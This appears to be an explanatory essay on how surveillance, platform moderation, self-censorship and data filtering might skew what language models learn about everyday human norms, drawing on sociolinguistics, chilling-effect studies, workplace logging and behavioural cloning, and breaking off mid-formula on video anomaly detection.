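# Does training on monitored, moderated and censored data change what AI models learn about human norms?

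## How could monitoring change what a model learns about normal behaviour?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their information about people from text that people wrote. If a model predicts that dinner guests will bring wine, or that a friend will consider half an hour a long wait, it learned this from the forum posts, novels, news reports and other text its developer collected.

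Much of the writing that models train on comes from people who knew that an employer, a government or strangers might read it. Platforms then deleted some of it and promoted some of it, some governments blocked material they disliked, and developers discarded more before training. A model therefore learns about normal behaviour from a record that may represent it poorly. The size and direction of the mismatch depend on several steps that people tend to group together as "surveillance".

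### How word counts become expectations

A model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text or other records. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in the corpus, usually a word or part of a word. As Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in *Language Models*, a loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores for better matches, and the training procedure slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to lower the score. They compare this to finding the deepest valley in a mountain range at night by feeling for the steepest way down.

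The form of the score is what ties the model to frequencies. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred sentences that begin "On Monday he arrived", and that seven of them go on with "late" and ninety-three with "early". A model that gives "late" the probability $q$ and "early" the rest has an average loss of

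$$-0.07\log q - 0.93\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at exactly $q = 0.07$. The best the model can do is to reproduce the frequency. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general version: minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, between the training data and the model. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) has a name for the target, the empirical next-token distribution, meaning how often each token follows a given string in the training data. Real training only approximates it. Most long strings occur once or never, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

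Nothing in this procedure refers to the world outside the text, and how often something appears in text can differ greatly from how often it happens. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" occurred 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, so a model that reproduced only those two counts would expect lateness about 94% of the time. "Murdered" occurred some 2.8 million times and "hugged" about 610,000. Gordon and Van Durme attribute such gaps to reporting bias rather than censorship: people leave out what their readers already know and write about what interests them. A corpus would therefore misstate the frequency of ordinary acts even in a world without cameras or moderators, and any measure of what monitoring adds has to start from that distorted baseline.

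### What people do and what they approve of

A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) illustrated this distinction from social psychology with an experiment on littering. The researchers tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. When the researchers had strewn the floor with rubbish beforehand, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when the floor had been swept. The rubbish changed the evidence about what other people do, without changing the fact that hardly anyone approves of littering. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project, reports that Bergquist and colleagues tested the idea again in 2021 and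 also found that the surroundings mattered, although in their data even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule.

A corpus contains evidence about both descriptive norms (what people do) and injunctive norms (what people approve of), and monitoring can distort one without affecting the other. Suppose a city starts using people's own posts as evidence to fine them for littering. People stop admitting to littering but still complain about it. A model trained on these posts could learn correctly that people disapprove of littering but badly underestimate how many people do it. This distinction matters when interpreting a value probe, which is a test that infers a model's norms or attitudes from its answers, its word probabilities or its internal representations. "Is it acceptable to drop a cup in the street?" tests the injunctive norm and "How many people here drop their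 cups in the street?" tests the descriptive norm, so a good answer to one is weak evidence that the model would answer the other well.

Models also confuse what is common with what is ideal or compulsory when no censorship is involved. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that their answers drift away from what is statistically likely and towards an ideal. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues placed a newcomer built on a language model in a group of agents who answered "No response." unless its messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol. When the established agents also had habits that nobody enforced (another symbol, the made-up word "velmish"), the newcomer copied the habits along with the rule, and it kept doing so even when the experimenters penalised needless copying. The newcomer was learning from examples during a conversation,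 so the result bears on pretraining only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a system that learns from what is common will not reliably identify what is compulsory.

### From an act to a line in the corpus

Several decisions affect whether and how an act appears in a training corpus, and people who are not thinking about training a model make most of them. The person who does something decides whether to mention it, where, and how truthfully. A platform then applies content moderation, removing, restricting or demoting posts under its rules, while its ranking system promotes other posts. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects what is publicly accessible. The developer then runs data filters, which are rules or classifiers that drop documents before training. The crudest filter is a blocklist, which drops any document containing a listed word.

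Social scientists who study behaviour through online traces have had to work through the same steps, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) catalogues the errors that can enter at each one. A platform's rules, its design and its users' worries about privacy all affect what people post. The people on the platform are an uneven sample of the population, and the researcher's search terms miss some relevant posts. *TED-On* also notes that a user who holds back from posting anything relevant looks exactly like a person who never joined, which is a problem for anyone trying to repair a corpus afterwards.

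Developers have too much data to read it all themselves. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). The survey describes selection as a function that assigns each document the number of times the model will see it, with zero meaning that the developer drops it. The number usually depends on a score, such as how closely the document resembles a Wikipedia article. Frank accounts of petty misconduct seldom resemble one, so a score like this could exclude them.

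These steps fit into one line of bookkeeping. Let $p_b$ be the true share of people who engage in behaviour $b$, $d_b$ the chance that such a person discloses it in writing, $s_b$ the chance that the account survives moderation, collection and filtering, and $c_b$ the average number of copies of each surviving account in the finished corpus. The apparent share of the behaviour is then

$$q_b = \frac{p_b\,d_b\,s_b\,c_b}{\sum_j p_j\,d_j\,s_j\,c_j},$$

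where the sum runs over all the behaviours in question, $b$ included.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 do X. The other 800 each write one account of what they do instead, and all of these accounts remain in the data. Half of the 200 write nothing about it, and moderation removes 40% of what the rest write.

| Stage | Accounts of X | Other accounts | Apparent share of X |
|---|---|---|---|
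| Actual conduct | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After half of the 200 stay silent | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| After moderation removes 40% of the rest | 60 | 800 | 7% |
| If ranking leads to five copies of each survivor | 300 | 800 | 27% |

The same silence and deletions can make X look about a third as common as it is, or more common than it is, depending on how many copies of each surviving text the corpus contains. With between three and four copies of each, the errors cancel and X happens to appear at its true frequency. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the fact that censorship or self-censorship took place.

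Moderation distorts the share of X only when it removes accounts of X at a different rate from other accounts. If it had removed 40% of everybody's accounts, the share would have stayed at 11%, so the number of posts a platform deletes is by itself a poor guide to the damage. The effect of copies depends on whether the developer later removes near-duplicate documents, as many do. A thorough pass would take the 300 accounts back to about 60 and the share back to 7%, though retellings in fresh words might get through. Nobody can work out $p$ from the corpus alone, because the apparent share would also be 7% if 7% of people did X and nobody had hidden or deleted anything. Telling these cases apart requires an outside record of conduct.

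The formula treats the hundred reticent people as silent, but under pressure some would write that they behave like everyone else. If all of them did, X would fall to 60 accounts out of 960, or 6%. The formula also pools all accounts regardless of context, whereas a language model can learn that people write differently under their own names than in anonymous confessions, and can use the surrounding words to distinguish the two.

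### Three kinds of monitored material

Strictly, "monitored data" means records of people under observation, or text by people who expect to be observed. These two kinds of data work differently from each other and from text that someone selected after it was written.

Surveillance itself produces camera footage, keystroke logs and browsing histories. These records largely don't depend on people choosing to disclose what they do, since a camera also records people who would never have written about it. But being watched can change how people behave. If they behave better on camera, $p$ changes in the formula, and the footage is accurate about watched behaviour but misleading about unwatched behaviour. The records also don't cover everyone. *When survey science met web tracking* deals with browsing data from participants who willingly install a tracker on their own devices, and it catalogues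 the errors in such data even though the tracking is unobtrusive.

When people write expecting a reader they fear, the term that changes is $d$. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or behaviour because they fear being watched or punished. There is a separate empirical literature on how much people actually hold back.

Moderators, censors and filters act on $s$ and $c$, even if the writer was candid. The categories overlap, though. Sen and colleagues note that contributors censor themselves to avoid strict moderation and bans. A single policy can therefore lower both the chance that someone writes a post and the chance that it lasts.

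State-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or curates, whether or not it is labelled, fits the scheme least well. It can add accounts of acts that never happened, which would require an extra term in the numerator. The strongest experiments on models study this kind of media, but they concern politics. Findings about how a model describes a ruling party do not carry over to how it describes lateness or littering.

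### What one might expect to find

Monitoring may give models too compliant a picture of normal behaviour, because they don't see what people hide to avoid trouble or what moderators remove. A study of models trained on images and captions, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), offers some support from an unrelated field. People rarely count objects or describe their relative positions when captioning a photograph. The paper estimates that only 0.1% of captions in one very large collection contain real spatial description. On tests of the skills these captions neglect, open-source models scored on average 54 points below humans. Neither more data nor bigger models closed the gap, but annotations written specifically to supply the missing information did help. The comparison with monitoring is limited because captioners leave out what is obvious, whereas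 people under observation hide risky conduct, which can still enter the training data through sources such as court reports, novels and neighbours' complaints.

Those other routes are one reason to expect the opposite error, a picture that is too extreme. People who learn of immoral acts online tend to report more outrage than people who witness such acts in person, which *Morality in the anthropocene* takes as a sign that the online acts are worse. Small groups can also look large online. *Citizens Versus the Internet* gives the example of flat-Earth believers, whom people rarely meet in the street but can easily find on Facebook. *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) argues that the norms social media generate are often more extreme than those offline. In the formula, this means $c$ is large for rare conduct. All three works are about what human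 readers see, and whether the exaggeration reaches a model depends on how much of that material its developer kept.

A third possibility is that the corpus, despite its faults, could reflect behaviour more accurately than a survey would. People who fill in a questionnaire know that a researcher will read it and may change their answers to look better. People who post, search or buy things online are usually unaware of any study, and Sen and colleagues see an advantage in using these online traces because researchers can observe behaviour directly instead of relying on self-report. This comparison is easy to overlook because surveys are often the only standard available for judging the model.

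Monitoring may instead make little difference, because text reveals much that nobody sets out to state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs (Gordon and Van Durme's example), and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep daily. Larger models seem better at using such hints. Earlier work had found that small models exaggerate reporting bias, but *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) concludes from tests on the typical colours of objects that much larger models can overcome some forms of it. Colours are an easy case, though, because nobody has a motive to lie about them.

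The best evidence on this side for everyday conduct comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 555 Americans rated how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview, and models predicted the average rating for each of 555 combinations. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did, and three later models each beat at least 96% of participants. The comparison was a little unequal, because the models had to predict the average while the participants gave their own views. GPT-4.5 also made some odd errors, such as rating reading in church at 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, when people rated it at 6.4. A more important limitation is that the study covers injunctive norms, so it shows that models can predict what Americans approve of, but not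 whether they can predict what Americans do.

The success also does not extend well across societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, ran a similar comparison across 90 societies with four recent models. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half as large as in the survey, and for many situations the models only weakly predicted which societies were stricter. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. One explanation the researchers offer is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, this is another case where what people disclose affects what models learn, but here monitoring is not the cause.

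The models in both studies were finished assistants, which makes it harder to infer what they learned from the corpus. Post-training, which uses example answers and preferences to turn a text predictor into an assistant, can also shift a model's expectations. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that models without post-training were better at predicting real people's choices in multi-round games in roughly nine out of ten comparisons. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the corpus therefore often examine a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. They may also use continued pretraining, in which they give an existing model further next-word training on a chosen set of documents and compare its answers before and after.

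## Do people speak and act differently when they know they are watched?

In the previous section's formula, knowing that someone is watching can lower $p$, the share of people who do something, or $d$, the chance that they write about it. Linguists faced both problems long before anyone trained a model on web text. They wanted to record ordinary speech, but people kept talking carefully when they were being recorded.

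### The observer's paradox and the imagined audience

The American linguist William Labov, in *Some principles of linguistic methodology* (1972), gave the name "observer's paradox" to the problem that linguists have to observe "how people speak when they are not being observed". He argued that nobody has only one style of speech, and that styles range from casual to formal depending on how much attention speakers give to their own words. The most casual style, which he called the vernacular, is the most regular and so the most useful to linguists. But systematic observation makes people give more attention to their speech, and even a tape recorder makes it more formal.

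Labov had several ways to reduce the effect of observation on speech, none of them complete. One was to ask a question so absorbing that people forgot the interview, such as whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. As an eighteen-year-old New Yorker described hanging from a ship's masthead by his fingernails, his "-ing" endings turned into "-in'" and his "th" moved closer to "t" and "d". Labov also recorded friends or families together, with the interviewer gradually withdrawing from the conversation. At one dinner table in East Atlanta, a question about life spans started an argument about who had worked harder in the old days, which continued for another five minutes without prompting. In New York department stores, he skipped the interview and noted how sales staff spoke to him as a customer. He thought the effect of recording never quite disappeared from group sessions,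 and that quick anonymous observation had errors of its own. He advised combining methods that have different sources of error and trusting the findings they agree on.

Labov was writing about pronunciation and grammar, so applying the paradox to what people admit doing goes beyond his evidence. If it does apply, public writing should be near the formal end of people's range of styles, since writers can revise it and know that strangers may read it. The effect should also vary by subject. Labov found that death and danger, sex, and moral indignation were the three themes that got the widest range of people talking. Someone's story about an unfair punishment may therefore be less guarded than their account of an ordinary day at work. He also warned that people who answer direct questions about their language tend to report how they should speak (the injunctive norm) instead of how they do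 speak (the descriptive norm).

*Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) argues that a speaker's style depends mainly on who is listening. It distinguishes the addressee, whom the speaker is talking to; the auditor, who is part of the conversation but is not being addressed; the overhearer, whom the speaker knows about but does not include; and the eavesdropper, whom the speaker does not know about. Each has less influence on style than the one before, and the eavesdropper has none. Much of Bell's evidence came from other linguists' recordings. A Hawaiian speaker nicknamed Sailor shifted three features of his creole towards standard English by 62% on average when an outside linguist interviewed him, and by 29% when the linguist joined his group of friends. In Bell's own data, four New Zealand newsreaders changed how they pronounced the "t" between vowels depending on which of two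 radio stations they were reading for. The topic and setting stayed the same, so the change is hard to explain by how much attention they paid to their speech.

On this account, a crawler that a writer has never thought about is an eavesdropper and cannot affect the writing, because writers adjust to the readers they expect. An employer or a police officer who reads a public post is usually an overhearer, so their influence should be weak. But Bell had no measurements for overhearers, and he called his guess that influence halves at each step pure supposition. A listener's power may also matter more than their distance from the conversation. Bell cites research on Persian speakers, who switch to a formal pronoun when talking to a close friend if their boss is there.

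Bell's speakers usually knew who was in the room, but someone posting on Twitter may reach a friend, a parent and an employer with the same sentence. *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately* (Marwick and boyd, 2011) calls this flattening of several audiences into one "context collapse". Private accounts do not solve it, because the approved followers may be people the user would normally keep apart. Marwick and boyd talked to Twitter users about how they coped. Some concealed subjects or aimed one post at several groups, and others treated their account as a personal brand. A user who drops anything that might offend any reader will write cautiously, while a user with a following to please may exaggerate, so context collapse does not always make posts blander. Neither kind of post is a good guide to what the person would have told one friend.

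### Deleted posts after Hong Kong's security law

The best large-scale evidence about writing comes from Hong Kong, where the fear was political. On 30 June 2020 China's legislature enacted a national security law for Hong Kong with broad, vague offences, and the police arrested at least 100 people under it within six months. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) took about 264,000 tweets that Hong Kong users had posted in 2019 and archivists had saved at the time, then checked in 2022 which were still online. They did the same for users in three other cities and for a control group of randomly sampled users.

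| | Hong Kong | Taipei | New York | Tokyo | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts now private | 8.9% | 11.1% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Accounts gone | 14.9% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Tweets gone from accounts still public | 34.1% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 15.0% |
| All 2019 tweets no longer accessible | 55.8% | 47.5% | 45.1% | 45.9% | 45.7% |

Hong Kong users were more than twice as likely as the control group to have deleted past tweets. According to the paper's abstract, they were also over a third more likely to "delete or restrict" their accounts, but that figure comes from restriction alone, since the two groups deleted accounts at nearly the same rate.

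Deletion rates in the other cities make the result look less dramatic. New Yorkers had little reason to fear the law but still deleted 28.6% of their tweets, so the control group's 15.0% is at least as unusual as Hong Kong's 34.1%. Taipei's rate was close to Hong Kong's. Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese users were also wary, because the law applies outside Hong Kong and some of them travel to China. That is plausible, but it does not explain New York's rate. A check made in 2022 also cannot show when a tweet disappeared, and some may have disappeared before the law existed.

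In their second analysis, Wang and Mayer studied what people went on posting, using about 7 million tweets by 1,500 Hong Kong users from January 2019 to May 2022 and 8 million by a control group of the same size. They searched these for politically sensitive keywords, starting from lists of terms that Chinese chat apps often censor. In Hong Kong, the share of sensitive tweets peaked during the 2019 protests, rose again in the summer of 2020, dropped quickly after July and did not recover. Tweets about travel, food, art and entertainment held steady. Tweets about Covid kept declining even when a large wave hit the city in March 2022. Wang and Mayer do not separate the law from other causes, and the protests had made the earlier period unusually political. They point to a similar pattern in Turkey, where Tanash and colleagues found a surge of deletions and fewer sensitive tweets after the failed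 coup of 2016.

Deletion is a separate problem from silence, because a crawler collects only what is online on the day it visits. If one crawler had collected all these tweets in 2019, another in 2022 would have found only 44 of every 100 Hong Kong tweets and 54 of every 100 control tweets. Hong Kong's weight relative to the control group would have shrunk by about a fifth. In the formula, this lowers $s$, the chance that an account survives, even though the writer removed it rather than a moderator. Wang and Mayer used old archives to measure this loss, and a developer who trains on an old archive avoids it.

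Late collection may also change the mix of topics, but the evidence for this is less clear. Of the Hong Kong tweets with sensitive keywords, 36.4% had become inaccessible, compared with 29.5% in New York, which is consistent with fear driving some of the deletions. But the rate for Hong Kong tweets in general was 55.8%. If the two rates are comparable, sensitive topics would be over-represented among the tweets still available. All the other cities show the same gap, so Wang and Mayer may have calculated the two rates differently.

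Wang and Mayer define self-censorship to include falsifying what one says as well as withholding it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one does not hold. This distorts a corpus more than silence does, and it can also distort the evidence about a different norm. A man who quietly ignores a workplace rule leaves a gap in the evidence about what people do. If he also praises the rule in public, he adds false evidence about what people approve of. Counts of deleted tweets and keywords cannot detect this, because a sincere post and an insincere one may have identical wording.

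Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, asked users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, why they censor themselves. Of the 526 valid respondents, 61% wanted to avoid suspension and 48% wanted to avoid a police summons, but 43% worried that other users would report or bully them. Some said they didn't want acquaintances to notice them. Respondents held back more on current events and the pandemic than on humour and video games. They were also more careful when reposting than when commenting, perhaps because a repost appears on the user's own page. Some used satire or coded spellings instead of keeping quiet.

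The survey can't be used to estimate how common self-censorship is, because its participants volunteered and one of the screening questions asked whether they practised it. Most were also young women. Still, as in the Hong Kong study, people held back on subjects where they expected trouble and kept talking about games and food. This gives some reason to think a model can learn about everyday life from what people say when they are watched. There is less reason to think so for everyday misconduct, such as dodging a fare or lying to a manager, because people may well expect trouble for discussing it and neither study measured whether they hold back.

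### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked about mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In Bell's terms, the agency went from eavesdropper to overhearer, because people now knew it might be listening. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for a reaction among Wikipedia readers. He picked 48 English articles that matched a list of terrorism keywords from the US Department of Homeland Security, including "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", and followed their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

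The average fell from about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 to 2.25 million after it. The paper calls this a drop of approximately 19.5%, though its own averages give 19.0%. An average cannot distinguish a sudden fall from a slow decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted a segmented regression, in which views $Y_t$ in month $t$ follow

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

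Here $D_t$ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, $P_t$ is the number of months since the disclosures, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. $\beta_1$ is the existing trend, $\beta_2$ is the sudden jump, and $\beta_3$ is the change in trend.

| Articles | Estimated immediate fall in views |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | over 30% |
| The same without "Hamas" | just under 25% |
| 30 that raised the most privacy concern | about 26% |
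| 23 on domestic security | just over 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | about 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | about 15% |

Press reports gave conflicting numbers because they used different measures. The 20% figure is close to the difference in averages, while the "nearly 30 percent" reported by Reuters (Menn, 2016) is closer to the estimates of the immediate fall. Neither figure is adjusted for the drop of about 15% in views across Wikipedia that month. Penney subtracts this drop and gets a fall of about 10 percentage points, twice the 5% drop that Marthews and Tucker had found in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms.

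One objection is that readers may have lost interest in terrorism by the summer, after the Boston Marathon bombing put it in the news in April. News strongly affects how often people view these articles. In Penney's data, the "Hamas" article had about 72,000 views in most months, but 1.2 million in July 2014, during the fighting in Gaza.

The best reply comes from the comparison articles. People who read about terrorism probably also read about security agencies, but have less reason to be nervous about doing so, and views of the security articles show no lasting change of direction. The evidence on the immediate fall is less clear. After Penney removed outliers, views of the security articles also fell, by 19%. He calls this statistically insignificant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. After he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure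 to resemble the last, the fall for the security articles shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the fall for the terrorism articles stayed at 25%. That supports a chilling effect if interest in the Department of Homeland Security fades at about the same pace as interest in car bombs, which nobody has shown.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by about 26,000 when the "Hamas" article was excluded, but the trend did not change significantly when it was included. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, adds that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift would pull the later trend down even if nobody was afraid, although it should have affected the comparison articles as well.

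Penney measured page views, which give a language model no text to learn from. He leaves open whether people who write and edit Wikipedia reacted differently from those who only read it. His results do show how a chilling effect might work without any threat of punishment, since nobody was prosecuting people for looking things up. But when he asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint.

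### What people keep from chatbots

Some conversations with chatbots may end up as training data. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) predicts that chatbot users will become guarded once they believe a company is recording and reusing what they type. He bases this partly on his own research on social media, in which some participants who became aware of monitoring posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. His essay gives no figures.

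The direct evidence so far comes mostly from interviews. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a chatbot with an added privacy panel and had to censor private details in their messages. Seven of them said the experience had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. One had started removing or faking private details, a small-scale case of falsification. Another had never realised how much they were giving away. So people do hold back once they are reminded that their messages are recorded, but these participants had apparently held back little before then. Chat logs from people who haven't been reminded could be fairly candid.

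People seem more bothered by readers they know. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) is about people who share a single chatbot account and can see each other's conversations. Many participants wondered before typing how a message would look to someone else. They changed their tone or avoided sensitive subjects, and some opened separate free accounts for a few private conversations. Others deliberately left messages to display an opinion or show what they knew. This is context collapse again, since people nominally address the chatbot but their audience is flatmates or colleagues. The study provides little evidence about how people treat the company that runs the service.

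Labov similarly noticed that interviewers from inside a community got closer to everyday speech, but that many members could not talk to them as freely as to a stranger. Whether a chatbot should present itself as a stranger is an open design question. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), one version of a chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would stay free of prior judgement, and the other as a companion who would get to know the user over time. These introductions suggest that a record of past conversations could make people warier or more trusting.

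### Anonymity, habit and null results

Some studies find little reaction to being watched. In *How we browse* (2021), participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. The researchers compared the amount of browsing in each week because they expected participants to be most aware of the recording at the start. In a survey afterwards, only 2 of 31 participants said they had changed their behaviour, which agreed with the browsing data. This is evidence against a large initial reaction that wears off. However, comparing the two weeks could not reveal sites that someone avoided throughout, and people who greatly mind being recorded would probably not have signed up.

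Penney also reviews research that does not fit easily with his own result. In an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert, the risk that embarrassing behaviour would become public online did not make people behave more conventionally. Trepte and colleagues found that people who had been harassed online changed what information they posted, but not how they managed their audiences.

Anonymity should weaken the effect, since readers have a harder time punishing a writer they cannot identify. A change on Weibo provides a partial test. In March 2022, the platform made users less anonymous by starting to display their locations, based on their internet addresses. Among Chen and colleagues' respondents, 82% disliked the change, but nearly half said it had not significantly altered how much they censored themselves, and somewhat fewer said they would censor themselves more. These are people's own estimates,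 and the platform and the police could presumably already identify many of them. Losing anonymity might matter more on a forum where people had been anonymous before.

The evidence on whether people get used to being watched is mixed. Bell reports a study by Douglas-Cowie in which Northern Irish villagers talked to an English outsider, and all of them used less standard speech in the second hour than in the first. The opposite happened to the diarist in *I, Robot?* (2025), who used a speech aid that logged everything it said aloud. Over the first two weeks, the diarist increasingly avoided words and phrases that would have been normal in conversation, even in late-night talks with a close friend. This is only one person's experience, but the diarist's explanation was that speech normally vanishes and the log made it permanent. The villagers only had to get used to a stranger in the room,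 whereas new people can read a log years later, as the Hong Kong users who went back to delete their old tweets may have realised.

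## What do models learn from workplace logs, camera footage and other direct records of behaviour?

For anything within range of a keystroke logger or doorbell camera, the chance of disclosure ($d$ in the earlier formula) is close to 1. Direct records therefore capture more of the behaviour that people leave out of written accounts, although someone still chooses where to put the sensor and which recordings to keep. But these records contain very little about what anyone thought of the behaviour.

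### Imitation from logs

A developer who wants a model to use a computer as people do first divides the log into pairs. Each pair consists of a situation $x$, such as the current screen and the last few actions, and the action $a$ that the person took next, such as clicking "Save". For every situation, the model gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make

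$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)$$

as small as possible, where $\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the action in the log. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, with actions instead of words, so the best the model can do is again to reproduce the recorded frequencies.

Suppose 100 employees open a compulsory page of safety rules. Eighty click "Next" at once and twenty read the page first. The most accurate model of their behaviour gives clicking at once a probability of 0.8. If the developer builds an agent that always takes the most probable action, the agent will skip the page every time, even though a fifth of the employees read it.

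The log shows how many employees skip the page, so it gives good evidence of the descriptive norm but almost none of the injunctive norm. The same 80 clicks could come from an office where managers call the page a formality, or from one where skipping it is a serious offence that nobody punishes.

Logs also tend to leave out people's reasons. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Many of her patients had chronic illnesses, and she often needed interpreters for those who spoke little English. A model trained on the appointment times alone could learn that she was slow, but not why, or that her patients might have valued the extra time.

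Another weakness is that skilled employees seldom end up on unfamiliar screens, so a model that goes astray has few examples of how to recover. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going astray at each of 100 steps. It would spend about one step astray on average if it always recovered at the next step, and about 37 if it never recovered. The lack of examples affects what the model learns about norms as well as its competence, because what someone does after sending a confidential file to the wrong person reveals more about workplace norms than many files sent correctly.

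### Meta's keystrokes and Enron's emails

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related apps and websites, with occasional screenshots for context, according to internal memos reported by Reuters (Paul and Horwitz, 2026). Meta wanted to build agents that carry out work tasks by themselves, and its models still struggled with dropdown menus, keyboard shortcuts and similar features. A spokesperson said that the company would use the data only to train models and never to assess employees' performance.

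Employees could not opt out at first, and many objected. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* that more than 1,500 signed a petition. At a staff meeting, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that models improve by "watching really smart people do things". In June the company let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. It also offered full exemptions to some groups, including people who regularly handle sensitive information.

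WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* then reported that anyone inside the company could have accessed potentially sensitive data from employees' laptops. Meta suspended the programme and said it was investigating but had no indication that employees had accessed any of the data improperly. By mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended but not cancelled. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. It has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

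Observation probably does little harm for the stated purpose, since people have no reason to open a dropdown menu differently when someone is watching. The risk is greater if a model also learns work habits from the same logs, such as how long people spend on personal errands or whether they check a colleague's work before approving it. Meta began notifying about 8,000 employees of layoffs in May, so the remaining employees had a reason to look busy regardless of what the company promised about performance reviews.

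The concessions to staff would also have changed the data. When employees pause the tool for personal banking, personal errands look rarer in the data than they are. Exempting people who regularly handle sensitive information removes many of the best examples of how to treat it carefully. There are good reasons for both measures, but they would leave a model with a less complete picture of office life. In an opt-in programme, the people who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

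The best-known workplace record used to train language models is a collection of emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the emails in 2003 while investigating the manipulation of energy markets in the western United States. The version researchers commonly use has about half a million messages from about 150 people, most of them senior managers. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI included these emails in the Pile, a public training corpus. They make up less than one gigabyte of its roughly 825 gigabytes.

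Enron's employees knew that their employer owned the email system, but few can have expected strangers to read their messages about lunch, football or a difficult boss. In Bell's terms, these later readers were eavesdroppers and could not have influenced the writing. Unlike click logs, the emails also show colleagues praising, teasing and complaining about each other, so a model can learn from them which behaviour annoyed people as well as which was common.

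The Enron emails are a poor sample of working life. They come from a particular set of people who interested investigators at a company under suspicion, and most employees of most companies never attract a federal inquiry. Curators later removed some messages at the request of people who appeared in them, who were presumably more likely to object to embarrassing messages than to dull ones. The emails also make up such a small share of the Pile that they could hardly have changed much of what a model learned about office behaviour in general.

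### How a system learns "normal" from video

Cameras produce far more footage than anyone can watch, so engineers have built video anomaly detection systems to pick out unusual moments. In one common design, engineers train a neural network on many hours of footage to predict each frame from the few before it. The system then raises an alert when the difference between predicted and real frames in new footage exceeds a threshold. Nobody has to define an offence, because the system treats whatever it predicts badly as abnormal.

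The connection with frequency is close to the one in language models. If $f_t$ is the real frame at time $t$, $\hat f_t$ the predicted one, and prediction errors follow a bell curve with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then

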